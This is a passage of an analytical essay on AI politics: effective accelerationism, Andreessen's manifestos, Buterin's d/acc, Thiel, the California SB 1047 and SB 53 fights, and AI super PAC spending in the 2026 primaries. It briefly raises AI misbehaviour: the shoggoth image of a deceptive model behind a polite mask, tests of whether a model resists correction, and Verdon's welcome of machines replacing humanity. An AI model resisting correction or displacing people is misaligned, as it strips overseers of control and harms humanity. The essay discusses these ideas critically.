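The accusation also fits the industry as a whole poorly. If talk of catastrophe sold AI, we would expect more companies to use it. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, the CEO of Nvidia, has probably gained more from the AI boom than anyone, and in 2023 he told a *New Yorker* writer who was worried about AI that it was no different from how microwaves work. Warnings may help sales only for a company whose brand is caution, which would explain why Anthropic warns and Nvidia doesn't. But that doesn't explain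 where the brand came from, and Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they had anything to sell.

A company can profit from a warning that is both sincere and correct. Altman's bomb comparison also implies that Anthropic created the danger it warns about. Anthropic answers that others would have created it anyway, and in June it expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. GPT-5.5's result in the British test suggests that OpenAI, at least, was already close.

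If a warning would bring in business whether or not the company believed it, the warning is weak evidence of what the company believes. Anthropic's strategy practically guarantees that its warnings will bring in business. The "calculated bet" in Claude's constitution only works if careful developers stay at the frontier, which takes customers, and Anthropic wins customers partly by telling them how dangerous AI could be if less careful developers build it.

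## Effective accelerationism on X and among venture capitalists

When Altman mocked Anthropic's bomb shelters, he joined an argument that people in AI had been having for years on Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022 and later renamed X. Along with many jokes, the argument produced a movement called effective accelerationism (e/acc), which some well-known investors joined. Posting takes so little effort that posts are poor evidence of what these investors believed, and even poorer evidence of how they invested. Their reasoning still matters because some of them later funded campaigns against AI regulation.

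### Jokes, a monster and a tag

After ChatGPT came out, p(doom) spread from rationalist forums into ordinary conversation in the industry. Aaron Levie, the CEO of the software company Box, told the New York Times in late 2023 that it came up at almost every dinner. People offered a percentage when they met, much as they might mention where they worked. Listeners could tell which side they were on about as easily from a joke figure as from a considered one.

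In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two shoggoths. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, these are shapeless, many-eyed creatures that turn on the beings who made them as slaves. One shoggoth stood for GPT-3 after it had learned to predict text. The other stood for the same model after training on human feedback, and differed only in having a small smiley-face mask.

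It is fair to draw the mask small, because InstructGPT's feedback training was tiny compared with GPT-3's original training. Polite behavior learned that late is weak evidence of how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Tetraspace told the New York Times that the creature stood for a way of thinking foreign to ours, which needn't be evil. But the drawing also suggests that a single creature with its own purposes sits behind the mask, and nothing in the InstructGPT experiment supports that. A model that only predicts text will continue a saint's letter or a murderer's, and neither character is obviously the model's own.

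Some people who wanted to halt AI development added a pause symbol to their profile names, and their opponents added "e/acc". In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés compares the turnover of such labels among technologists to fast fashion. Roose's *The Automation Race* reports that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his profile by December 2023. By then Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, had signalled his support, and Altman had told the movement's leading account "you cannot out-accelerate me".

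### Verdon's argument from physics

The account "Beff Jezos" introduced effective accelerationism in a tweet in May 2022. Several people replied asking what on earth it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Guillaume Verdon, a French-Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing and AI at Google, ran the account. He later said that friends who built powerful technologies got depressed because everyone told them they were bad, so he wanted an ideology in which engineers were the heroes.

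In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous founder, published the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures and uses up more.
2. Life is matter of this kind, and by making copies of itself it uses energy faster.
3. Intelligence helps living things find new resources.
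4. Companies, states and markets do the same on a larger scale, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence.
5. People should therefore speed the process up, by building AI and eventually by spreading into space.

The first step comes from the physicist Jeremy England, whose theory is contested. It draws on Crooks's theorem, which concerns entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread into unusable forms. A process that produces entropy *S* is e^(*S*/*k*) times as likely as its exact reverse, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *S* is 10*k*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and this imbalance is why broken eggs don't reassemble.

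But the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse, so it doesn't establish the *Notes*' claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that use more energy. That claim would require ranking all possible futures by energy use. England's work does compare different outcomes, but entropy is only one of several factors in that comparison, along with others such as how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another. Emptywheel's *Techbro Theories Of Everything* doubts whether England himself would consider the process central to all evolution.

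The second law of thermodynamics also does not determine how fast a change happens. At normal pressure it favours diamond turning into graphite, but this happens too slowly to notice.

The *Notes* also make a more practical argument against regulation, which is that officials see only part of an economy, rely on simple models of it, and spread their mistakes to everyone below them. They argue that competition works better because firms try many things at once. They support this with a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which states that average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies. If half of an economy consists of firms growing at 10% a year and half of firms that aren't growing, average growth is 5%, and it rises by about a quarter of a percentage point a year at first because the faster firms become a larger part of the economy. If every firm grew at 5%, average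 growth would stay at 5%.

Venture capitalists will recognise this, because their funds work the same way. But variety helps only if the survivors can carry on after a failure, and if one company's AI caused extinction, there would be no survivors. The *Notes* make a good case for letting start-ups fail, but they need a separate argument that none of those failures could cause extinction.

### A description becomes a duty

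The first four steps describe the world, and the fifth tells people what to do. The *Notes* connect them with a call to follow the "will of the universe". In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres calls this a mistake any philosophy undergraduate would spot, because what is the case need not be what ought to be. A reader commenting on the original post made the same point with the example of a doctor who won't treat a patient's cancer and instead talks about the nutrients her body will return to the soil.

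Some defenders reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That doesn't show that people have a duty to help bring the outcome about. If the outcome is certain, nobody needs to work for it, and if people can prevent it, they still need a reason not to.

A better defence starts from something people already value. Verdon says he wants to carry consciousness to the stars, and that stagnation is far more dangerous than growth. Anyone who wants conscious life to last has some reason to spread it beyond one planet, which requires better technology. Many effective altruists would agree. But this defence doesn't rely on the physics. It depends on whether AI is more likely to spread conscious life or end it, which people worried about AI were already asking.

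Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or nearly zero. The *Notes* add, without giving evidence, that no one needs to fear an intelligent machine without consciousness, because conscious rivals would outcompete it.

Verdon also means something different by catastrophe. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he wants to protect life as a whole. He might therefore see the replacement of humanity by conscious machines as a success, though it would be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer and supporter of effective accelerationism, openly argued that such a replacement would be evolution rather than extinction, Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*.

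Accepting the theory can even make a person more worried. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes existential risk seriously "not in spite of, but because of" its author's sympathy with e/acc. If evolution favours whatever captures resources best, people who want humanity to survive have good reason to worry about building something that captures resources better than humans do.

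Many supporters ignore the physics. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, told Dodds that e/acc meant using more progress to solve the problems that progress causes, and that he was worried about job losses. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* favors the *Notes* over the other founding texts, but its author describes himself as more moderate in practice. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, saw e/acc mainly as a "cultural counterforce" to people who spread gloom about technology.

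Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds he thought e/acc soothed researchers who earn enormous salaries automating other people's jobs by giving them a cosmic story with themselves as the heroes. This guess at motive is hostile, but it is close to what Verdon said he had set out to do.

### Verdon's chips

On 6 November 2023, the evening of an OpenAI developer event, hundreds of people went to an e/acc party in a San Francisco nightclub. A banner read "Accelerate or Die". The musician Grimes played, though she said she deeply disagreed with the movement. One of the sponsors was Extropic, a chip company Verdon founded in 2022.

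Few people knew then that Extropic's CEO, Verdon, was Beff Jezos. *Forbes* identified him on 1 December, partly by comparing recordings of Verdon's and Jezos's voices. Three days later, Extropic (2023) announced that it had raised $14.1 million in a round led by Kindred Ventures. The investors included Tan, the Shopify founder Tobias Lütke and Balaji Srinivasan, whose ideas about new kinds of states Verdon had praised in the *Notes*. In the announcement, Extropic wrote of wielding "the techno-capital machine", a favourite e/acc phrase, but did not mention that Verdon was Beff Jezos.

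An ordinary chip spends energy suppressing electrical noise so that it gives the same answer every time. Generative AI repeatedly has to pick an outcome at random, with some outcomes more likely than others, and Extropic's chip is meant to do this directly, using the noise in its transistors as the source of randomness. The company says the chip could use orders of magnitude less energy on some tasks.

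The product is slightly odd for Verdon, who thinks civilisation should use as much energy as it can. He could answer that people do far more calculation when it gets cheaper.

Investors' views of Beff Jezos's philosophy did not have to determine whether they backed his chip company, Extropic. Andreessen named Jezos among the "patron saints" of his 2023 manifesto, but Andreessen's firm is not among the investors Extropic listed, though the list was incomplete. In January 2026 the firm co-led a $475 million seed round for Unconventional AI, another start-up developing a new approach to AI hardware, according to Fortune (2026). That round was 34 times the size of Extropic's seed round. The two rounds took place more than two years apart, and Unconventional's founder, Naveen Rao, had once run Intel's AI business, so commercial reasons could explain the difference.

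The US government may become the next big backer of Verdon's company, Extropic. On 29 July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the Commerce Department for up to $75 million, to deploy its first production chips and have a later version made in America. The letter isn't binding, and payment depends on a final agreement and technical milestones, although Hemmadi (2026), in *Extropic gets US$75M from U.S. government for more efficient chips*, treats the money as settled. AnySilicon gives a range of $30 million to $75 million for Extropic, one of seven companies that could receive up to $874 million between them.

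According to NIST, the federal standards agency, the department will take a minority stake in each company it funds. Four years earlier, the *Notes* had recommended leaving the free market to find uses for a new technology. Verdon has now asked officials to choose a promising technology, which he had said they were bad at. This doesn't contradict his case against AI regulation, because a research subsidy isn't a safety rule.

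### Andreessen's answer to the worriers

Marc Andreessen made his case in more conventional terms in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words that he published on 6 June 2023. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he had written it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

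His case for AI begins with the claim that intelligence is responsible for most of what has improved human life. He argues that people would learn and discover more if everyone had a patient tutor, an assistant and a tireless scientific collaborator. Few people worried about AI risk would dispute this, as long as the AI systems followed instructions.

According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Andreessen attributes fear of AI to the "moral panic" that new technologies set off, and says two kinds of people keep it going. He calls them Baptists and bootleggers, after the groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States. Baptists thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers made more money selling it illegally while it was banned. In AI, the Baptists sincerely fear disaster, while the bootleggers are executives who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Andreessen says the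 bootleggers usually win because they understand what they are lobbying for.

This is a sensible warning about lobbying, and critics of Anthropic still make much the same charge. But the same analysis applies to both sides. A coalition against regulation can also contain sincere libertarians and investors whose start-ups would have to pay for compliance, and Andreessen is plausibly both. Whether the Baptists are right also doesn't depend on who their allies are.

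On extinction, Andreessen (2023) writes that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology." He argues that it is not alive, so it has no goals and will never want to kill anyone. Gowers once made this objection but no longer does, and the usual reply is still the chess program. The argument also conflicts with e/acc, so Andreessen and Verdon agree about the policy for nearly opposite reasons. Verdon looks forward to conscious machines that take over from us, while Andreessen says machines will no more come to life than a toaster will.

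Andreessen's other objection is harder to answer. He asks what observation would show the fear to be wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was near. Researchers can test parts of the argument, for example by checking whether a model resists correction, but a model's passing result doesn't show how a much stronger one would behave. Andreessen concludes that the fear is unscientific, though an engineer might conclude that something nobody can test in advance calls for more care.

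The essay goes on to four other worries:

- Harmful speech. Andreessen thinks efforts to stop AI from producing it will turn into censorship.
- Jobs. He argues that the amount of work isn't fixed, so machines that raise productivity also create demand for new work.
- Inequality. He expects owners of AI to make the most money by selling it cheaply to everyone.
- Crime. He accepts that criminals will use AI, and would answer with existing laws and AI for defence.

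The argument about jobs assumes that people will remain better than machines at something. That was true of earlier machines, but AGI would change it. The answer on crime fits the first months of Project Glasswing fairly well, except that defenders needed a head start that a free market wouldn't have given them.

Andreessen says the greatest danger is that China will win the race for AI. He wants companies large and small to build as fast as they can, and open-source AI to spread freely. He and Martin Casado, a general partner at his firm, repeated the case on the firm's podcast in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

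### When is delay a form of murder?

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October 2023. It argues less and consists mostly of short declarations that begin "We believe". It claims that growth comes from people, resources or technology, and that only technology can keep producing it. Citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, it holds that markets use knowledge no planner could collect. It also claims that cheap energy and cheap intelligence will reinforce each other until almost everything is abundant.

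In the manifesto, Andreessen lists as enemies ideas that he thinks have demoralised society for sixty years. "Existential risk" comes first, ahead of sustainability, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but this is hard to reconcile with his best-known line, that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but was stopped from existing.

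Behind the insult is a real cost, and one can compare it with the benefit. Suppose AI would save *L* lives a year, and a one-year delay would lower the probability of extinction by *δ*. With *N* people alive, the delay costs *L* lives and saves *N* × *δ* on average, so it is worth having if *δ* is greater than *L*/*N*. For a world of 8.2 billion people:

| Lives AI would save each year | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
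|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| 60 million, roughly every death there is | 0.73 percentage points |

Even if AI would abolish death, and even counting only people alive today, a year's delay that lowered the risk from 5% to 4.2% would save more lives than it lost, in expectation. Andreessen can still say that there is no risk to lower, or that a delay wouldn't lower it, and the second claim is quite plausible for a delay in one country. But his argument then depends on those claims, and it isn't a crime to reach a different estimate.

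### Khosla, and a pledge without penalties

Vinod Khosla also dismissed the risk of extinction, without joining e/acc. In December 2023 he told a Fortune conference that sentient AI was about as likely to kill us all as an asteroid, and "not worthy of a conversation", Robison (2023) reported. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5%, which covers a somewhat broader outcome and has no deadline, is 50,000 times as high. Khosla did not explain why his estimate was so much lower.

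Khosla was far more worried about China, which he thought might use thousands of bots to influence individual voters. Andreessen shared the worry about China, but they drew opposite conclusions about open-source AI. In March 2024 Khosla asked on X whether anyone would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project, and Andreessen attacked the comparison at length. Khosla had invested early in OpenAI, which kept its best models closed, while Andreessen's firm had backed Mistral, a French company that gave models away. Both men may have been sincere, but their positions also suited their investments.

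Reid Hoffman, another early backer of OpenAI, took a milder position at the same conference. He said that people should pay attention to the risks, but that "the real important thing is to not fumble the future".

In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a group founded by General Catalyst and other venture firms, published voluntary commitments for start-ups and their investors, with advice from the Commerce Department. The commitments covered ordinary good practice, such as testing products, anticipating harm and being open about both. Andreessen replied "Absolutely not" on X, Axios reported, and other opponents of regulation also objected.

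The commitments annoyed critics even though they had no penalties and barely touched on extinction. The critics had some reason to expect that a voluntary standard with a government department's support would later become compulsory. Signatories gave up very little, since a firm could sign, reassure the pension funds whose money it managed and invest exactly as before. Refusing was just as easy, and it could attract founders who disliked rules.

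### Buterin's third position

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delay costs lives. But he thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that outcompetes ours, and he took the risk of human extinction seriously.

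His alternative, defensive accelerationism or d/acc, is for people to speed up technologies that make defence easier rather than those that make attack easier. Better air filters and faster vaccines protect against engineered diseases, and software that programmers can prove correct protects against hackers. He also included tools that help people judge what is true, such as the notes that X users add to misleading posts. Markets underfund many of these technologies because a filter that stops an epidemic also benefits people who never paid for it.

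Buterin shared one of e/acc's fears, that safety rules could hand control of AI to a few companies or governments, and he preferred defences that nobody has to be in charge of. Such defences might not work against an AI much cleverer than its opponents, and he seems to have shared this concern. In January 2025 he suggested that if milder measures failed, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Someone would have to control this power, so he proposed requiring several international bodies to agree.

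### The Antichrist and centralised AI

Peter Thiel, who once funded Yudkowsky's institute, came to fear efforts to prevent AI catastrophe more than the catastrophe itself. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and newspapers soon obtained recordings. He spoke on the same subject in Rome in March 2026.

In Thiel's reading of the Bible, the Antichrist wins power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising peace and safety. He thinks nuclear weapons, climate change and AI all give people a reason to accept a world government, which nobody could escape once it existed. He said the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

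Thiel's worry is reasonable without the theology. Yudkowsky wants states to enforce his worldwide halt by military means if necessary, and Bostrom has asked whether dangerous inventions might one day require global surveillance. A tyranny that never ended would itself be an existential catastrophe by most definitions. But a treaty limiting a few very large data centres would fall far short of creating a world state. Governments have restricted nuclear and biological weapons by treaty for decades and are still independent rivals. Thiel also doesn't show that the AI race will leave power any less concentrated.

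In June 2026 Andreessen, Casado and Verdon all attacked centralised AI. Verdon had already warned in the *Notes* in 2022 that a hierarchy fails badly when the people at the top become corrupt. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 illustrated how much can depend on a single decision.

The usual remedy is to let many people own powerful AI, so that good systems can hold bad ones in check. Torres compares this to the gun lobby's claim that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. The remedy works if defence can keep up with attack, but the maintainers in Project Glasswing couldn't repair flaws nearly as fast as Mythos Preview found them. If anyone could have downloaded the model, attackers could have used it to search for the unrepaired flaws, and nobody could have withdrawn it. Critics of centralisation are right that whoever controls a restricted model may abuse that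 power, but this doesn't make it safe to release every model.

### Nobody knows how many people this is

No published study seems to have counted the e/acc accounts on X, mapped who follows them or surveyed a proper sample of their owners. This is partly because X ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023. The movement also has no formal membership to count. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who sought allies in it, told Dodds that he couldn't find any conferences, meetings or foundations, only people who had adopted the name.

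The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Hundreds of people came to the nightclub, though some presumably came to see Grimes. About 65 people, including some well-known founders and investors, came to a gathering that Pandey organised. Dodds also cites a poll in which 75% of Americans were concerned about existential risk, but it surveyed the general public, so it can't show what engineers or investors think.

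Even a good count of posts would not explain how venture capitalists invest. Researchers would have to compare what many of them wrote with what they later invested in, and account for investors praising companies they already own. They would also need to include the investors who never post, who may well manage most of the money.

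## Investors against California's SB 1047, and the election money that followed

Investors faced a concrete legal threat to their returns in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Venture firms fought it, and when similar bills followed, some investors began spending heavily on elections. Much of that spending is on the public record.

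### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to very few models. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the definition of a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. On chips that perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That costs $139 million at $2 an hour but only $69 million at $1, so the law would have stopped covering new models of that size as computing got cheaper. A company that further trained somebody else's covered model took on the developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on that training.

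The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the kinds of harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also lists serious crime by a model acting largely on its own, which is the closest the list comes to the loss of control that worries Christiano.

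California's *SB 1047* required developers to protect a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training it. They then had to test the model, and the bill barred its release if there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

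If a violation caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million, on top of any damages.

### Three claims about the bill

The start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the opposition. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken America's lead in AI. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that Y Combinator's letter carried the names of more than 140 companies. In July, Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz had published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which argued that regulation protects giant companies from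 start-ups. They promised to support or oppose politicians of either party on that issue alone.

The most alarming claim was that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee what their models would do. Wiener called this false in a July letter to both firms, published online by the campaign for the bill (Safe Secure AI, 2024). An early version did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so they could have been prosecuted for knowingly lying to the state, but not for failing to predict a model's behavior. Amendments in August removed the perjury provision, and the final bill had no criminal penalties for developers.

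Opponents also said the bill would overwhelm start-ups with liability. The blogger thezvi answers in *Guide to SB 1047* that a company spending less than $100 million on training a model had no duties under the bill except to provide some protection for whistleblowers. Other companies had to take reasonable care, the standard courts already apply in negligence cases. This answers the objection for nearly every company that signed Y Combinator's letter, but less well for the few start-ups that had raised enough to train frontier models, which are the ones in which a venture firm has the most money. No one knew, either, what a court would consider reasonable care in an industry with so few established practices.

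The argument about open models, which anyone can download and modify, was better. A coalition letter from the think tank R Street Institute concedes that the bill would not have banned any existing open model, but calls it "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open AI near the frontier. Users can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. Under the bill, the original developer would have remained responsible for a modified copy unless the person modifying it had spent more than $10 million, so a careful developer would have had to consider whether the model was safe without those safeguards. Start-ups that had no duties under the bill could still have suffered if Meta had stopped giving away its best models.

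Supporters replied that the shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open model of that summer, was trained with less than half the computing that would have brought it under the bill. So the bill would not "effectively ban" open releases, as opponents had said it would, but it would have discouraged some later ones. Discouraging the open release of a model with the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview would have served the bill's purpose.

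Lovely's *Lies and deception* traces how a mistaken claim about SB 1047 spread. Members of Congress who opposed the bill complained in a letter that it made developers follow official guidance that did not exist. A sponsor of the bill replied that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, still cited the members' letter when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members in its own letter.

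### The companies choose sides, and Newsom vetoes

Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July and got many of them. The August amendments dropped a planned state agency for AI and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead. Musk, who owned an AI company the law would have covered, wrote on X that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill.

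The state Assembly approved the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to that day's report in Fortune (2024). Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in risky settings.

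Investors had called the bill a threat to small companies, but one of Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing it was that it did not cover small models. He may still have listened to the investors, since he may have had other reasons that he did not state. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for advice on new rules. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had argued against the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her start-up, World Labs.

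### Was it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest firms, gets the state to write rules for the firms' benefit. Andreessen accuses the executives he calls "bootleggers" of using fear of AI to get such rules. Rules can favor large firms when compliance costs the same whatever a company's size. If it costs $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that sells $10 billion a year and half the revenue of one that sells $10 million.

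Large companies did not lobby for SB 1047 and its costs did not fall on small ones, so the bill does not look like an attempt by large companies to hold back smaller rivals. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found no big technology company in favour. Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, IBM opposed it outright and Meta had "concerns". Every major developer, including Anthropic, was either lobbying against it or belonged to a trade group that was, although members don't always agree with their trade groups. Transformer also points out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which spoke for small companies against big ones, both owned stakes in OpenAI, which made them an odd choice for that role.

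Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, and it listed parts of the bill's approach that needed improvement. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the law's main duties apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators added a revenue threshold, at first $100 million, to spare start-ups, according to an earlier Assembly analysis. Developers above the threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release, but the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

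Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs still complained that SB 53 might squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies. That seems unlikely, since most of the law does not apply to a start-up without much revenue, even if it trains a frontier model. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, which would have suited a large company that already had to follow them.

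New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised the bill and said its fines could endanger smaller companies. A company trying to crush small rivals would be very unlikely to raise that concern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version that December, and Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it.

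A narrower criticism of Anthropic still holds. Anthropic had published its own safety policy since 2023, so a law requiring such policies would have added little burden and made its approach to safety look like the official standard. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar documents and would have gained nearly as much.

### David Sacks and the "doomer industrial complex"

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding on X to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks said the company was mainly to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. He also attacked a "doomer industrial complex", meaning the donors, nonprofits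 and researchers who warn about AI.

Amodei replied a week later that it made no sense for Anthropic to damage start-ups, which were among its most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted small companies. The second point is stronger, because a company may have start-ups as customers and still want fewer of them as competitors. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence, since state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, most of them on matters such as faked images, hiring and chatbots.

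Sacks was right that a few rich people, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, pay for much of the work on AI risk. Many of the groups they fund also know each other well. That is a reason to check the groups' claims, but it doesn't make them false. Andreessen and Horowitz, who are on Sacks's side, gave more to a single political network in this election cycle than the $41 million in grants that Tallinn's main funding channel listed for 2024.

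### The money moves to elections

In December 2024 Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). Eight months later the founders of his firm put $25 million into Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums for or against a candidate as long as they don't coordinate with a campaign.

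The network launched in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million and support friendly candidates in both parties, according to Fortune (2025). It wanted one national set of AI rules that would override the states' laws. It says it favours regulation by Congress, but Congress had passed nothing comparable to SB 53, so overriding state laws before Congress acted would have left developers with very few rules.

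Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, followed within months. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. It told reporters in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future had announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its super PACs' filings show about $81 million. Pledges or gifts to its nonprofit could explain the gap.

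The figures below come from federal filings, except for Anthropic's gift to the nonprofit, which the company disclosed itself. The filings are compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, and in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million to the nonprofit; Amodei and five colleagues, $3.2 million to a super PAC |
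| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Part spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $15 million for him |

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. The condition matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that pays for its other work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Tallinn's investments similarly freed other investors' money to go to rival companies.

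### Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a former software engineer in New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress that his party was almost sure to hold. Leading the Future made him its first big target. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an early advertisement that said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

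Defeating one candidate could be worth $8 million to the network if it discouraged other legislators from regulating AI. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores warned it would have that effect. But the attacks also made him famous and drew money to his side. Three AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting him, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Some of that money came from Anthropic employees who gave large sums in the two weeks before the vote.

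Bores's own campaign had drawn on the same community from the start. Only 12% of its donations came from the district, and it raised more in Berkeley, where many rationalists and effective altruists live, than in Manhattan, according to City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores' donations come from NY-12* (2026).

On 23 June Bores came second. Fortune (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, took 39% of the vote and had promised much the same policies on AI. In an article that the advocacy group Encode reposted, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores than to oppose him. Unlike Bores, Lasher wanted a moratorium on data centres, which could cost AI companies far more than a duty to publish safety plans.

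Public First also gained little from the race. It spent 57% of its election money on Bores, who lost, although it may have shown other legislators that somebody would defend them. With so many candidates and so much money on both sides, nobody can say how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out.

### What the money bought

Elsewhere the networks mostly won, because they mostly backed likely winners. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported by the summer won their primaries, and two were still awaiting results. Public First won every race it had entered except Bores's. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

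The advertisements often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one for a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men. The network would presumably have mentioned its views on AI more if it had believed voters shared them.

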